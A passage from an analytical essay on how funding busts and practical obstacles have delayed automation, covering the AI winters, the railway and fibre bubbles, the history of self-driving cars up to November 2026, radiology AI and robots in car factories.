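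DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and Wikipedia dates the cancellation of new AI spending under the Strategic Computing Initiative to 1988. The Initiative's managers turned to high-performance computing instead. Its work on speech recognition had gone well, but several other projects had disappointed, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts added to the pressure.

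Japan dropped the original goals of its Fifth Generation project in the 1990s, too late to have caused the American collapse of 1987. The project had influenced AI elsewhere mainly by prompting other governments to spend more to compete with it. Those governments had one less reason to spend as the project became less of a threat.

Haigh dates this winter from the late 1980s and says it lasted two decades. By 2010, books in English mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and no AI researcher received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. Both measures concern reputation more than research. Ted Senator writes in *Implications for AI Research* that AI busts have reduced research funding as well as commercial investment. But universities kept teaching the subject, and in 1988 a panel on the American curriculum named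 AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computer science. In South Korea, both AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### How much time the winters cost

Research that later proved essential continued through these changes in funding. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a method for training neural networks that works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed, so that a program can adjust them all. Developers still use it to train language models.

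The paper appeared near the height of the boom in expert systems, when most AI researchers had little interest in neural networks. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her widely used 1983 AI textbook. Their supporters carried on under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and AI's revival in the 2010s grew out of their work. Most of the funding lost in the collapse of 1987 had gone to expert systems, so the collapse may have done little harm to neural networks, which eventually succeeded. The boom before it may have held them back somewhat by drawing talented students towards expert systems.

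Douglas Lenat's Cyc, an ambitious project from the boom, survived the bust. Lenat wanted to give a computer common sense by writing down everyday knowledge as rules, which he expected to take about 2,000 person-years. An industrial consortium paid for the early work, and a private company took over the project in 1994. Cyc eventually had about 30 million rules but did not achieve what Lenat had hoped. It is only one project, but it is evidence against the idea that expert systems would have led to human-level AI if the funding had lasted.

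Hans Moravec gave another reason to doubt that the winters delayed AI much. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he argued that computers had been far too weak for AI to succeed. He estimated that matching the image processing in a human retina would take about 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, a typical AI program had only about 1 MIPS to run on. Computers became much cheaper during that period, but laboratories used the savings to give more researchers their own machines.

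On these figures, researchers in 1990 needed 100 million times more computing power than they had, and no research budget could have made up the difference. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, a budget ten times as large puts a laboratory 3.3 doublings, or about five years, ahead. If computing power was the only thing missing, a winter would have had to cut the money for computers by more than nine-tenths to delay AI by more than five years. Most of the improvement in computers came from companies selling to banks, offices and households, so it continued whatever happened to AI.

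Moravec's estimate for the brain was rough, and computers could do useful work in speech recognition and translation with much less computing power. His argument also allows for funding to matter, since a better-funded laboratory could have bought faster machines. But the general argument fits later history well. Neural networks became much more useful in the 2010s, when researchers trained them on far more data with far faster chips, using a central method that was already more than twenty years old.

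The loss of people is harder to measure. A student who left AI in 1990 to write database software took years of training with her, and a laboratory that closed could not simply reopen when the money returned. If half of all researchers had left for ten years, and progress were proportional to the number who remained, the field would have fallen five years behind. Haigh's membership figures rule out a loss on that scale in the 1970s, at least among people with an interest in AI. No equally good count exists for the 1990s, when many researchers continued their work under a different name.

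The AI winters could therefore plausibly have delayed progress by a few years, but probably not by as long as they lasted. This assumes computing power was the main obstacle. If the field instead lacked an idea that some discouraged student would have had in 1975, the delay may have been much longer.

### Railways, fibre and computer chips

AI's early funding collapses were small compared with those that have followed commercial booms. In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, Sorescu and colleagues (2018) examined the share prices of companies that brought 51 major innovations to market between 1825 and 2000. They found a bubble, meaning a rapid rise in price followed by a fall, in 37 of the 51 cases (73 percent). Bubbles were larger for more radical and more visible innovations, and companies sold more new shares when the bubble was larger. Shareholders who held their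 shares throughout a bubble still earned more than would otherwise have been expected.

So a bubble in AI shares would be normal for a major technology, and its bursting would not show that the technology had failed. The study measures share prices, so it cannot show how long a crash delays technical work. It also leaves out innovations that ran out of money during development, because all 51 in the study had reached the market.

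Some economists think that bubbles speed up innovation. In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025), the economics writer Tim Harford cites William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7 percent of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went to customers and others. Investors who keep so little of the benefit will normally invest too little, and the economist Randall Morck suggests that manias may make up for this, even though many investors lose money. If so, a boom in AI funding would bring human-level AI closer, which would offset at least some of the delay caused by a later bust.

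Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s is the best-documented case. Private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, paid for almost all the construction. At the peak in 1847 they invested £43.9 million, about 7 percent of the country's GDP. The figures below come from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

| Year | Investment (£ million) | Miles of railway open | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
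|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 6,032 | 11.4 | 1,890 |
| 1851 | 9.9 | 6,890 | 14.4 | 2,090 |
| 1855 | 11.3 | 8,280 | 20.5 | 2,476 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

Investors stopped paying because the railways earned too little. Odlyzko calculates that their plans made sense only if revenue reached about £60 million by around 1850, but it was £15 million in 1852. New routes drew traffic more slowly than promoters had promised. Investment fell by 77 percent in the four years after 1847, to roughly its level in the late 1830s.

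The network grew by three-quarters during the same four years. Companies had already spent so much on unfinished lines that shareholders preferred finishing them for a small return to abandoning them for none. Revenue rose every year, and by the mid-1850s revenue per mile had returned to about its 1845 level. In 1855, *The Economist* praised the railways as engineering but judged them "great failures" commercially, though passengers could still use them.

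Railway enthusiasts had expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and Britain reached its peak of some 24,000 miles only in the early 1920s. The crash does not explain this seventy-year gap, because nobody in 1850 had a use for that much railway. But the historian William Quinn told Harford that competing companies chose the routes during the boom, which left Britain with a very inefficient network that still causes problems.

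Telecommunications companies made a similar mistake in the late 1990s, and their spending shows that what remains after a crash depends on what the money bought. Odlyzko estimates that new long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States and licences for third-generation mobile phones in Europe each cost roughly 100 billion dollars or euros. The fibre remained available to later users after the crash, and engineers could increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. The licence fees went to governments and built no networks.

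Research on internet services also continued through the crash. Odlyzko recalls that between 2000 and 2002 it was unclear whether Google had a workable business, and other companies thought so little of search that Yahoo bought it from an outside supplier. Several start-ups and university groups were still able to keep working on search because a small team could improve a search engine with modest funds.

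Much of the money spent on AI goes on chips, which may be worth using for only three to six years before they fail or cost too much to run compared with newer ones. If AI companies stopped buying chips, they would eventually lose their computing capacity, whereas Victorian railway companies could run trains on the same route for generations. A data centre's buildings and power connections last longer than its chips, but they can't be used for computing without them.

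The loss would be slow at first, because in a boom most of the chips are new. Genewein and colleagues' estimates, mentioned earlier, imply that companies' purchases of computing power grow by a factor of 2.5 × 1.5, or 3.75, each year. Suppose that purchases grew at that rate and then stopped, and that every chip lasted four years. The companies would still have about 93 percent of their computing power after two years and 74 percent after three, but none after four.

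A two-year pause would therefore leave most of the equipment available for research. Existing AI models would also survive, since a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and run on other machines. But building a better model takes a new training run and more experiments. A railway company could earn more from the same track as towns grew along it, but competitors may soon surpass the product of an AI developer that stops spending.

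### From a few agencies to a few companies

AI still depends on a small number of funders, but they are now mostly large companies and their investors. In the 1970s, Congress could cut the field's largest source of money with a single law, and one council had similar power in Britain. Today, no single decision could stop most of the spending. But companies can still withdraw together, because they sell similar products to the same customers and will notice at about the same time if those customers stop buying. An essay in Technology's Stories describes how AI's earlier booms rested on promises of what the technology would one day do. Many funders can be disappointed at once if such promises aren't kept.

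The main protection AI lacked in the 1970s was paying customers. Haigh thinks the field was vulnerable to government cuts chiefly because it had produced nothing with clear commercial potential. Railway revenue kept rising after investors had pulled out, and AI companies with enough sales could likewise keep paying researchers after a crash. But sales can also collapse, as they did for expert systems when keeping the rules correct cost buyers more than the systems saved. Buyers could abandon current AI systems too if checking the output takes too much of their employees' time.

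The survival of neural network research through past funding collapses is less reassuring today. Its supporters needed little more than university salaries and ordinary computers, so they could wait for better hardware. Researchers with small budgets can still look for new algorithms, but they cannot test them at the scale of the largest models. Better hardware might also take longer to arrive. During the earlier winters, other customers paid for faster computers, but AI companies are now among the most important buyers of advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would have less money to develop the next generation.

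Funding returned after each of these collapses. DARPA resumed funding AI after about ten years, and American funding for machine translation resumed after about twenty. British investors started another railway boom in the 1860s, despite their losses in the 1840s. These gaps are a rough guide to how long a new AI winter might last, though commercial investors have often returned sooner than government agencies.

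The damage from an AI bust would depend largely on who had funded the boom. Quinn told Harford that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they did in the 1840s. Shareholders who lose their savings may be slow to invest again, but other people still have money to invest. If banks have lent heavily for data centres and the borrowers cannot repay, the banks may have to cut lending to everyone, including AI companies with plenty of customers.

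## Self-driving cars from 2004 to 2026

Self-driving cars are the best-documented attempt to automate a robust task. A driverless car has to handle whatever it meets on the road, and one mistake can kill someone within seconds. Self-driving cars have also been through a funding cycle, in which investment rises on high expectations and falls when results disappoint. Their history is therefore evidence about both practical obstacles and funding cycles as causes of delay, with firmer dates than the AI winters.

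### From desert races to paying passengers

Engineers had built self-steering vehicles long before 2004. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) recalls hearing Ernst Dickmanns announce in 1987 that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on the autobahn outside Munich. A motorway is a fairly easy place to start because it has no pedestrians and the traffic on each side moves in one direction.

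DARPA had given up on its autonomous land vehicle in the 1980s. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across roughly 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's won. DARPA moved the contest to mock city streets in November 2007, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars. Six of the eleven finalists finished. Google hired several of the contestants for a self-driving project that it began in 2009 and later turned into the company Waymo.

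The leaders of such projects then made bold promises. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk of Tesla, in statements that Brooks quotes from a magazine article, predicted in 2015 that his cars would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2019 he expected that the next year a million Teslas on the road would be able to drive without anyone paying attention. GM planned to carry passengers without drivers in 2019. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, once hoped that his son would not need a driving licence in 2020. Brooks answered Musk by predicting that no Tesla taxis would be working without a safety driver on the last day of 2020, and he was right.

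In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was not watching the road. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

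According to Brooks, every experimental driverless car on public roads in 2019 still carried a human who could take over, and Waymo's trial in Phoenix was open to only 400 approved people. Waymo first offered the general public rides with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

### The services running in November 2026

Waymo leads the American market. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (2026), and 100,000 a few months later, according to Human Progress. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (2026) gives 250,000 for April 2025 and 500,000 for March 2026. So weekly rides doubled in about three months in 2024, while the latest doubling took eleven months.

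Growth since then is harder to follow. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to put Waymo's California rides at about 357,000 a week in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent more than in April. In the spring, California supplied roughly two-thirds of Waymo's rides. If that share held, Waymo provided about 540,000 rides a week nationally in September, and probably more because it has expanded to new cities outside California. The company had hoped to reach a million a week during 2026.

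*Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports, from Waymo's own data, that the company's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver in five cities by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers, a difference too large to be due to chance. Waymo publishes the analysis itself, so the choice of comparison might explain some of the difference, but the bias would have to be very large to reverse the result.

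Tesla trails Waymo by much more in distance driven than in number of vehicles. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. Fourteen months later, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, was still cautious about whether the whole fleet no longer needed supervision. In September, TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla's unsupervised total at one million miles, about 200 million fewer than Waymo's. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about four injury crashes over a million miles, so one or two crashes more or fewer would change the conclusion about Tesla's safety.

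Tesla's fleet is growing quickly. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counts 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on Texas's register of driverless vehicles on 17 November, although a registered car may not be carrying passengers. About half of the Teslas are Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. Public rides in Cybercabs began in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November. Federal safety regulators opened an investigation into the Cybercab the day after its Austin launch.

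China also has several driverless services. Baidu said its Apollo Go cars were giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, as many as Waymo had given that spring. Pony.ai and WeRide also carry passengers in Chinese cities, and WeRide operates in Abu Dhabi. These companies had different regulators and investors from Waymo, yet they reached large-scale service at about the same time. American rules and funders are therefore unlikely to explain most of the wait.

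### What took the time

Driverless cars still mishandle rare events six years after the first public rides. In April and May 2026, some Waymo cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways. The company stopped its freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to change their software, and resumed the rides at the end of July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then suspended freeway rides in every market.

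CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have also had trouble with flooded streets and stopped school buses. The flooding led Waymo to pause service in Georgia and Texas, and the school bus problem led to a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. Cars also shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. These problems are uncommon and mostly unrelated, so fixing one doesn't help with the others. Together, such rare situations, known as the long tail, cause most of the remaining failures.

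The freeway ban also shows that a robust task can be held to a much stricter standard than a good average. The November construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and Waymo's cars cause far fewer injuries per mile than people do. California's regulator still judged that driving into areas where people are working on the road was an "imminent hazard". A human driver who did this would lose only their own licence, but a fault in shared software affects the whole fleet.

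It takes a long time to prove that self-driving cars are safe, even if they are, because human drivers so rarely have fatal crashes. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. If a fleet were only as safe as human drivers, its chance of covering N million miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−N/80). That chance falls to 5 percent at about 240 million miles, a distance Waymo reached only in 2026. A fleet involved in one fatal crash, regardless of fault, would need about 380 million miles to give the same confidence that it is safer than human drivers. Every major software change also weakens the evidence, because earlier versions drove most of the miles. Companies and regulators rely on injury crashes because these are common enough to show much sooner whether a fleet is safer.

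The cars also depend on advance mapping and human help. Waymo's system can drive without a human only in areas the company has already mapped, according to Infobae's *Waymo cerró un préstamo de USD 5.000 millones* (2026). When a car stops because it needs help, remote staff advise it. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California from July to September, or about one every 200 miles. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the same period, so its cars needed help about 800 times for every collision. Collisions fell by nearly a third from the previous quarter, but the rate of remote assistance per mile did not change. A company can earn money from cars that need help this often, but they do not yet do everything a taxi driver does.

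Regulators approve driverless cars one jurisdiction at a time. In some cities Waymo can go from mapping to paid rides within months, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* (2026), but it moves much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. In August 2026 California allowed it to expand from five counties to 18. Waymo operated in four cities in August 2024, ten in February 2026 and 15 by September 2026. The need for approval has therefore slowed the spread of driverless cars since 2020, but the recent pace of expansion suggests that it was not the main obstacle for long.

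Cost also held the companies back. The spinning laser sensor on many early test cars cost about $75,000, more than most of the cars. Waymo still combines laser sensors, radar and dozens of cameras, so that one kind of sensor can make up for the weaknesses of another. Tesla relies on cameras, and Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026) gives the Cybercab's price to private buyers as $29,990. If Tesla can match Waymo's safety at that price, its later start may not matter much.

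A cheaper car solves only part of the cost problem. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles last quarter without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before. The fare for each mile with a passenger therefore has to cover about 1.9 miles of driving. Ordinary taxis also drive empty, but unlike their owners, Waymo has to recover the cost of 17 years of research.

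### How long the gap was

The length of the gap between demonstration and product depends on which demonstration seems convincing and how large a service must be to count as a product. Dickmanns's announcement is the obvious starting point for freeways, and DARPA's 2007 contest is the obvious one for city streets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo's first freeway rides in California took place in November 2025.

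| Kind of driving | Demonstration | Later milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Autobahn drive, announced in 1987 | Driverless taxi rides on California freeways, November 2025 | 38 years |
| City streets | DARPA contest, November 2007 | Driverless rides for the public in part of Phoenix, October 2020 | 13 years |
| City streets | DARPA contest, November 2007 | 500,000 paid rides a week across ten markets, March 2026 | 18 years |

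The freeway figure makes the technology look slightly better than it is, because the service lasted about a year, with a break of more than two months, before California stopped it.

Most of the 38 years went on waiting for faster computers and better learning methods. Computers in 1987 were far too slow to recognise a pedestrian reliably, and the learning methods that made this practical spread only in the 2010s. The years after October 2020 look more like a delay, because Waymo then had a car that worked in one place and needed evidence, permits, cheaper vehicles and more cities. That period also included a lot of technical work, for example on the trouble with construction zones, so practical obstacles probably account for less than six years of the wait for city service.

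### Who kept paying

Ford and Volkswagen backed Argo AI, one of Waymo's main rivals, and closed it in October 2022. Ford had concluded that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off, and that driver-assistance features would make money sooner.

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. In December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand the business. The accident was the kind of rare event that makes up the long tail, and it helped to end one of the best-funded projects in the field.

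Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept funding Waymo, which closed a $5.6 billion round two months before GM gave up (Heinzl and Ludlow, 2024, *Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round from Alphabet, others*). In February 2026 Waymo raised another $16 billion, including $13 billion that Alphabet was to supply, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Investors valued the company at $126 billion, about four times analysts' estimate five years earlier. In October Waymo borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, cites a report that the interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, which suggests that lenders still see a fair amount of risk.

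Alphabet can afford to keep funding Waymo. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million from July to September 2026. That loss was about 5 percent of Alphabet's total operating income of $40.6 billion. Carmakers had thinner profits and were also paying for a shift to electric cars.

The departures of Ford, Volkswagen and GM seem to have done little to slow Waymo, the leading project, because it did not depend on them. If Alphabet had left too, the effect would have been much larger. Teslas began driving without a safety monitor in January 2026, a little over five years after Waymo opened in Phoenix, so a crude estimate is that American passengers would have waited five years longer for driverless rides. The delay may have been shorter, since Cruise was carrying passengers without drivers by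 2022 and might have found new backers if Waymo had gone.

One rich company can thus keep funding a difficult technology through a bust if the cost is small compared with its other profits. Building human-level AI costs far more. In the same quarter, Alphabet's capital expenditure, most of it for AI, was $51.4 billion, more than its operating income. No company can fund spending on that scale from its other profits for 17 years.

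### What driving implies for human-level AI

Brooks drew the most pessimistic conclusion, arguing that human-level AI would have to be able to drive and so could not arrive before cars that drive as well as people. Urmson had said in 2019 that driverless cars would spread onto the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. On those assumptions, human-level AI could not arrive before about 2049. Brooks expected it much later because he considered driving a very low bound.

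The logic is sound, for the same reason that adding physical work to the definition cannot bring the date forward, but the number is weak. A reader of the essay collected other interviews in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years, which would then take 30 to 50 years to spread. Replacing most of a country's cars takes decades even after the technology works, so Urmson's range may be little help in estimating when a car could first drive as well as a person. Brooks replied that Urmson meant cars that can go anywhere at any time without human help, and that limited services were only a step towards them.

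As of 2026, Waymo passes the three tests Brooks set for a real driverless taxi: it has no safety driver, members of the public choose the destination and pay, and the cars share ordinary streets with human drivers. Waymo did this without the rebuilt roads Brooks thought would be necessary. But nobody yet sells a car that can go everywhere people drive, so the bound Brooks described has not been reached.

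A deeper problem with using driving to predict when human-level AI will arrive is that automated researchers could help finish the driverless car. Brooks's ordering would still hold if cars that can drive anywhere arrived just one year before human-level AI, so we can't tell from the ordering alone whether both will arrive in the 2030s or the 2060s.

Andrej Karpathy led the AI work on Tesla's driver-assistance system from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalled an almost perfect ride in one of Google's cars about ten years earlier. He said that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time is only the first "nine", and that each further nine (99 percent, then 99.9 percent) takes about as much work as the last. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.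 Karpathy thinks production software has a similar gap between a demonstration and a finished product, because a single mistake can expose the private records of millions of people.

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, began betting at even odds that people would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten American cities by July 2023. He put the chance at 60 percent and made about a dozen such bets. When he lost, he wrote that the distance between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much larger than an outsider would guess from test scores. He also denied that experts had been wildly optimistic. Most of the people he consulted in 2016, including three who worked on self-driving cars, thought the chance was less than 50 percent, so the promises of Musk and others were a poor guide to informed opinion.

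Waymo opened its tenth market in February 2026, about two years and seven months after Christiano's deadline. After losing, he had guessed that reaching ten of the fifty largest American cities would take another two and a half years. His guess was very close, although Orlando, one of Waymo's ten markets, is too small to be among those fifty. Musk's forecast of complete autonomy by 2017 was at least nine years too early. Christiano, a fairly well-informed optimist, was off by much less than the field's reputation for failed promises suggests.

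Christiano warned against assuming that the need for reliability will delay the automation of other work as much as it delayed self-driving cars. Most driving is easy, and the job is largely to avoid failing in the rare moments that are hard. A driver makes many quick decisions without a chance to check them, whereas a programmer can run tests, ask a colleague to read the code and try it on a few users before releasing it to everyone.

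Karpathy and Christiano disagree less than they seem to, because they have different software in mind. Tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. That is usually enough for a company's internal sales report, where a missed error wastes an afternoon. But a security hole can pass every test and stay hidden until an attacker finds it, and by then the damage may be impossible to undo. Software for banks, hospitals and power grids is therefore more like driving than most programming is. Developers of such software can still spend a month checking a change, though, while a self-driving car has about a second to react.

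Driving also has constraints that most desk work lacks. A car's software has to run on a computer that fits in the vehicle and does not drain its battery, so engineers cannot make the model a hundred times larger, as they can in a data centre. A company entering a new city needs maps, vehicles, depots and often a permit, whereas it can sell a contract-drafting program across a whole country as soon as the program works. Medicine and some legal work do require licences, and regulators there may also judge a system by its most alarming failures.

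Of the problems self-driving cars have faced, the long tail of rare situations applies most widely to other kinds of work. An office manager also meets odd situations, and an AI system that handles the common ones will keep failing at the rest for a while. But in an office the system can usually stop and ask someone, and the delay lasts only minutes. Waymo's cars ask for help about once every 200 miles, which has been good enough to run a business but not to drive on the freeway. Systems for desk work could therefore earn money and keep investors interested long before they met the standard for human-level AI.

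Driving is a much better guide to physical work among other people, such as nursing, building and repairs. Like driving, that work involves irreversible errors, machines that have to be manufactured, and customers or regulators who want proof before they allow the machines in. Driving may even have been one of the easier cases, since roads have lanes, signs and shared rules, and a car can usually stop when its software can't interpret a situation. A robot electrician would have much less to guide it inside an old house. If such a robot were first convincingly demonstrated in 2027 and took as long as city driving did to reach the public, people could not rely on it before 2040.

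## Other attempts to automate human work

Self-driving cars may be an unusual case, since few other jobs require a worker to react within about a second to avoid killing someone. Engineers have also tried to automate reading medical scans, assembling cars, charging shoppers, handling loose objects and translating text. All five efforts fell behind their promoters' promises, though in some of them the machines worked but the business failed.

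### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten years, a period that ended in 2026.

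Radiologists have prospered in the meantime. Their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent across all occupations. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, describes a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technicians take the scans but do not interpret them, so the shortage is evidence of demand for scans but little evidence of how well software reads them.

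Hospitals have adopted the software anyway. Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) reports that American regulators had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI by early 2026, three-quarters of them for radiology. At the Mayo Clinic, one tool saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Some systems can now draft a preliminary interpretation (Wu, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, 2026), but a radiologist who relies on one still has to know enough to notice when it is wrong.

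Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly. In an email quoted in an article on Visit in Rajasthan, he said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The results are mixed even for image analysis. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, says in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that AI reads emergency chest and bone images about as well as an ordinary radiologist, but not as well as a specialist. He also thinks it creates more work than it saves. For example, the software may flag a nipple on a chest X-ray as a possible tumour, which may lead to unnecessary tests.

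Software that beat radiologists on average would not necessarily make them redundant. Assodigitale describes a hypothetical case from Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, in which AI finds 95 percent of lung nodules and radiologists find 90 percent. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss 0.5 percent (0.05 × 0.10), a tenth of what the software would miss alone. In practice a faint nodule is hard for both to find, so the benefit would be smaller. A hospital might still want both readings, because missing a cancer does so much harm.

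Radiologists also do much more than find abnormalities. The economist Joshua Gans heard Hinton's talk and found the argument compelling, but he and his co-authors later predicted that people would keep five roles in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term. These included choosing which image to take, guiding procedures as they happen and overruling the software. Ángel Morales of the Spanish radiology society told Xataka that European law would also prevent hospitals from dismissing their radiologists, even if the software surpassed them, because it treats AI diagnosis as high-risk and requires effective supervision by a radiologist.

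Employment is therefore a poor measure of what the software can do. If AI cut the time per scan by 20 percent and doctors ordered 25 percent more scans, hospitals would need the same number of radiologists (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist quoted by Issue Number One (2026), compares medical AI with self-driving cars in about 2010, when a test car needed more people than an ordinary one. Passengers waited another ten years for driverless rides. This is only one doctor's impression, but if the comparison holds, hospitals will not be able to leave scans entirely to software until well into the 2030s.

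### Car factories

Robots succeeded early at welding. At General Motors' plant in Lordstown, Ohio, machines did more than 90 percent of the body welding in 1970, compared with 20 to 40 percent at traditional plants, according to Weber's *GM Centennial* (2008). A weld is in the same place on every car body, so a robot can repeat a fixed movement without vision.

In the 1980s GM's chairman, Roger Smith, tried to automate much more of the company's factory work. GM had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by the end of the decade. Armstrong and Shah, in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, describe a plan for 4,000 at a single site in Saginaw, Michigan. The experimental axle plant that GM opened there had just over 50 robots. GM hoped the plant would eventually run with the lights off, but it never did, and the company closed it in August 1992.

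Robots at GM's new Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant smashed cars, fitted the wrong parts and sprayed paint everywhere, according to a University of Texas student project that drew on a 1991 magazine article. By late 1986, two of GM's newest plants employed more people and were less productive than many older factories belonging to its American competitors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. Smith conceded that "the software has been a problem."

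GM's most productive American plant at the time, a joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, used relatively little advanced technology. Toyota supplied the managers, and more than three-quarters of the workers had worked for GM at the same site. University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* attributes the plant's productivity to Toyota's methods, which included organising workers in teams and giving them more power to stop the line when they saw a defect. GM could therefore get most of what it wanted from robots by managing people better, which weakened the case for spending more on robots. The manufacturing researcher James Womack later told WardsAuto that buying, programming and maintaining a fully automated plant would cost far more than it saved in wages.

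Tesla made a similar mistake three decades later, in the same Fremont factory. Tesla (2017) told shareholders that it would be making more than 5,000 Model 3s a week at some point in the fourth quarter of that year. Fortune (2018) reported that it was making 2,020 a week at the end of March 2018. Elon Musk said he had scrapped a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts", and he wrote in an April post quoted by Fortune that "humans are underrated".

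Tesla (2018) admitted to adding "too much automation too quickly", although it said that body welding and most other automated work had gone very well. It brought people back for parts of the battery line, some material handling and two steps of final assembly. In the last week of June, Tesla made 5,031 Model 3s, about a fifth of them on an extra assembly line. The delay was only six months because people could take over the work that the robots couldn't do. Tesla put off its separate goal of fully automating those steps and gave no date.

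Final car assembly in Western Europe is still 20 to 35 percent automated, according to a consultant quoted in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?*. At BMW's new plant in Debrecen, Hungary, people do all the final assembly. One technical obstacle is the wiring harness, a floppy bundle of cables that only people can install in most factories. Another is reliability, because a line of 50 automated stations that each worked 99 percent of the time would run only about 61 percent of the time if any failure stopped the whole line. But the article's analysts attribute much of the slow progress to money, since carmakers with spare capacity have little reason to buy more robots.

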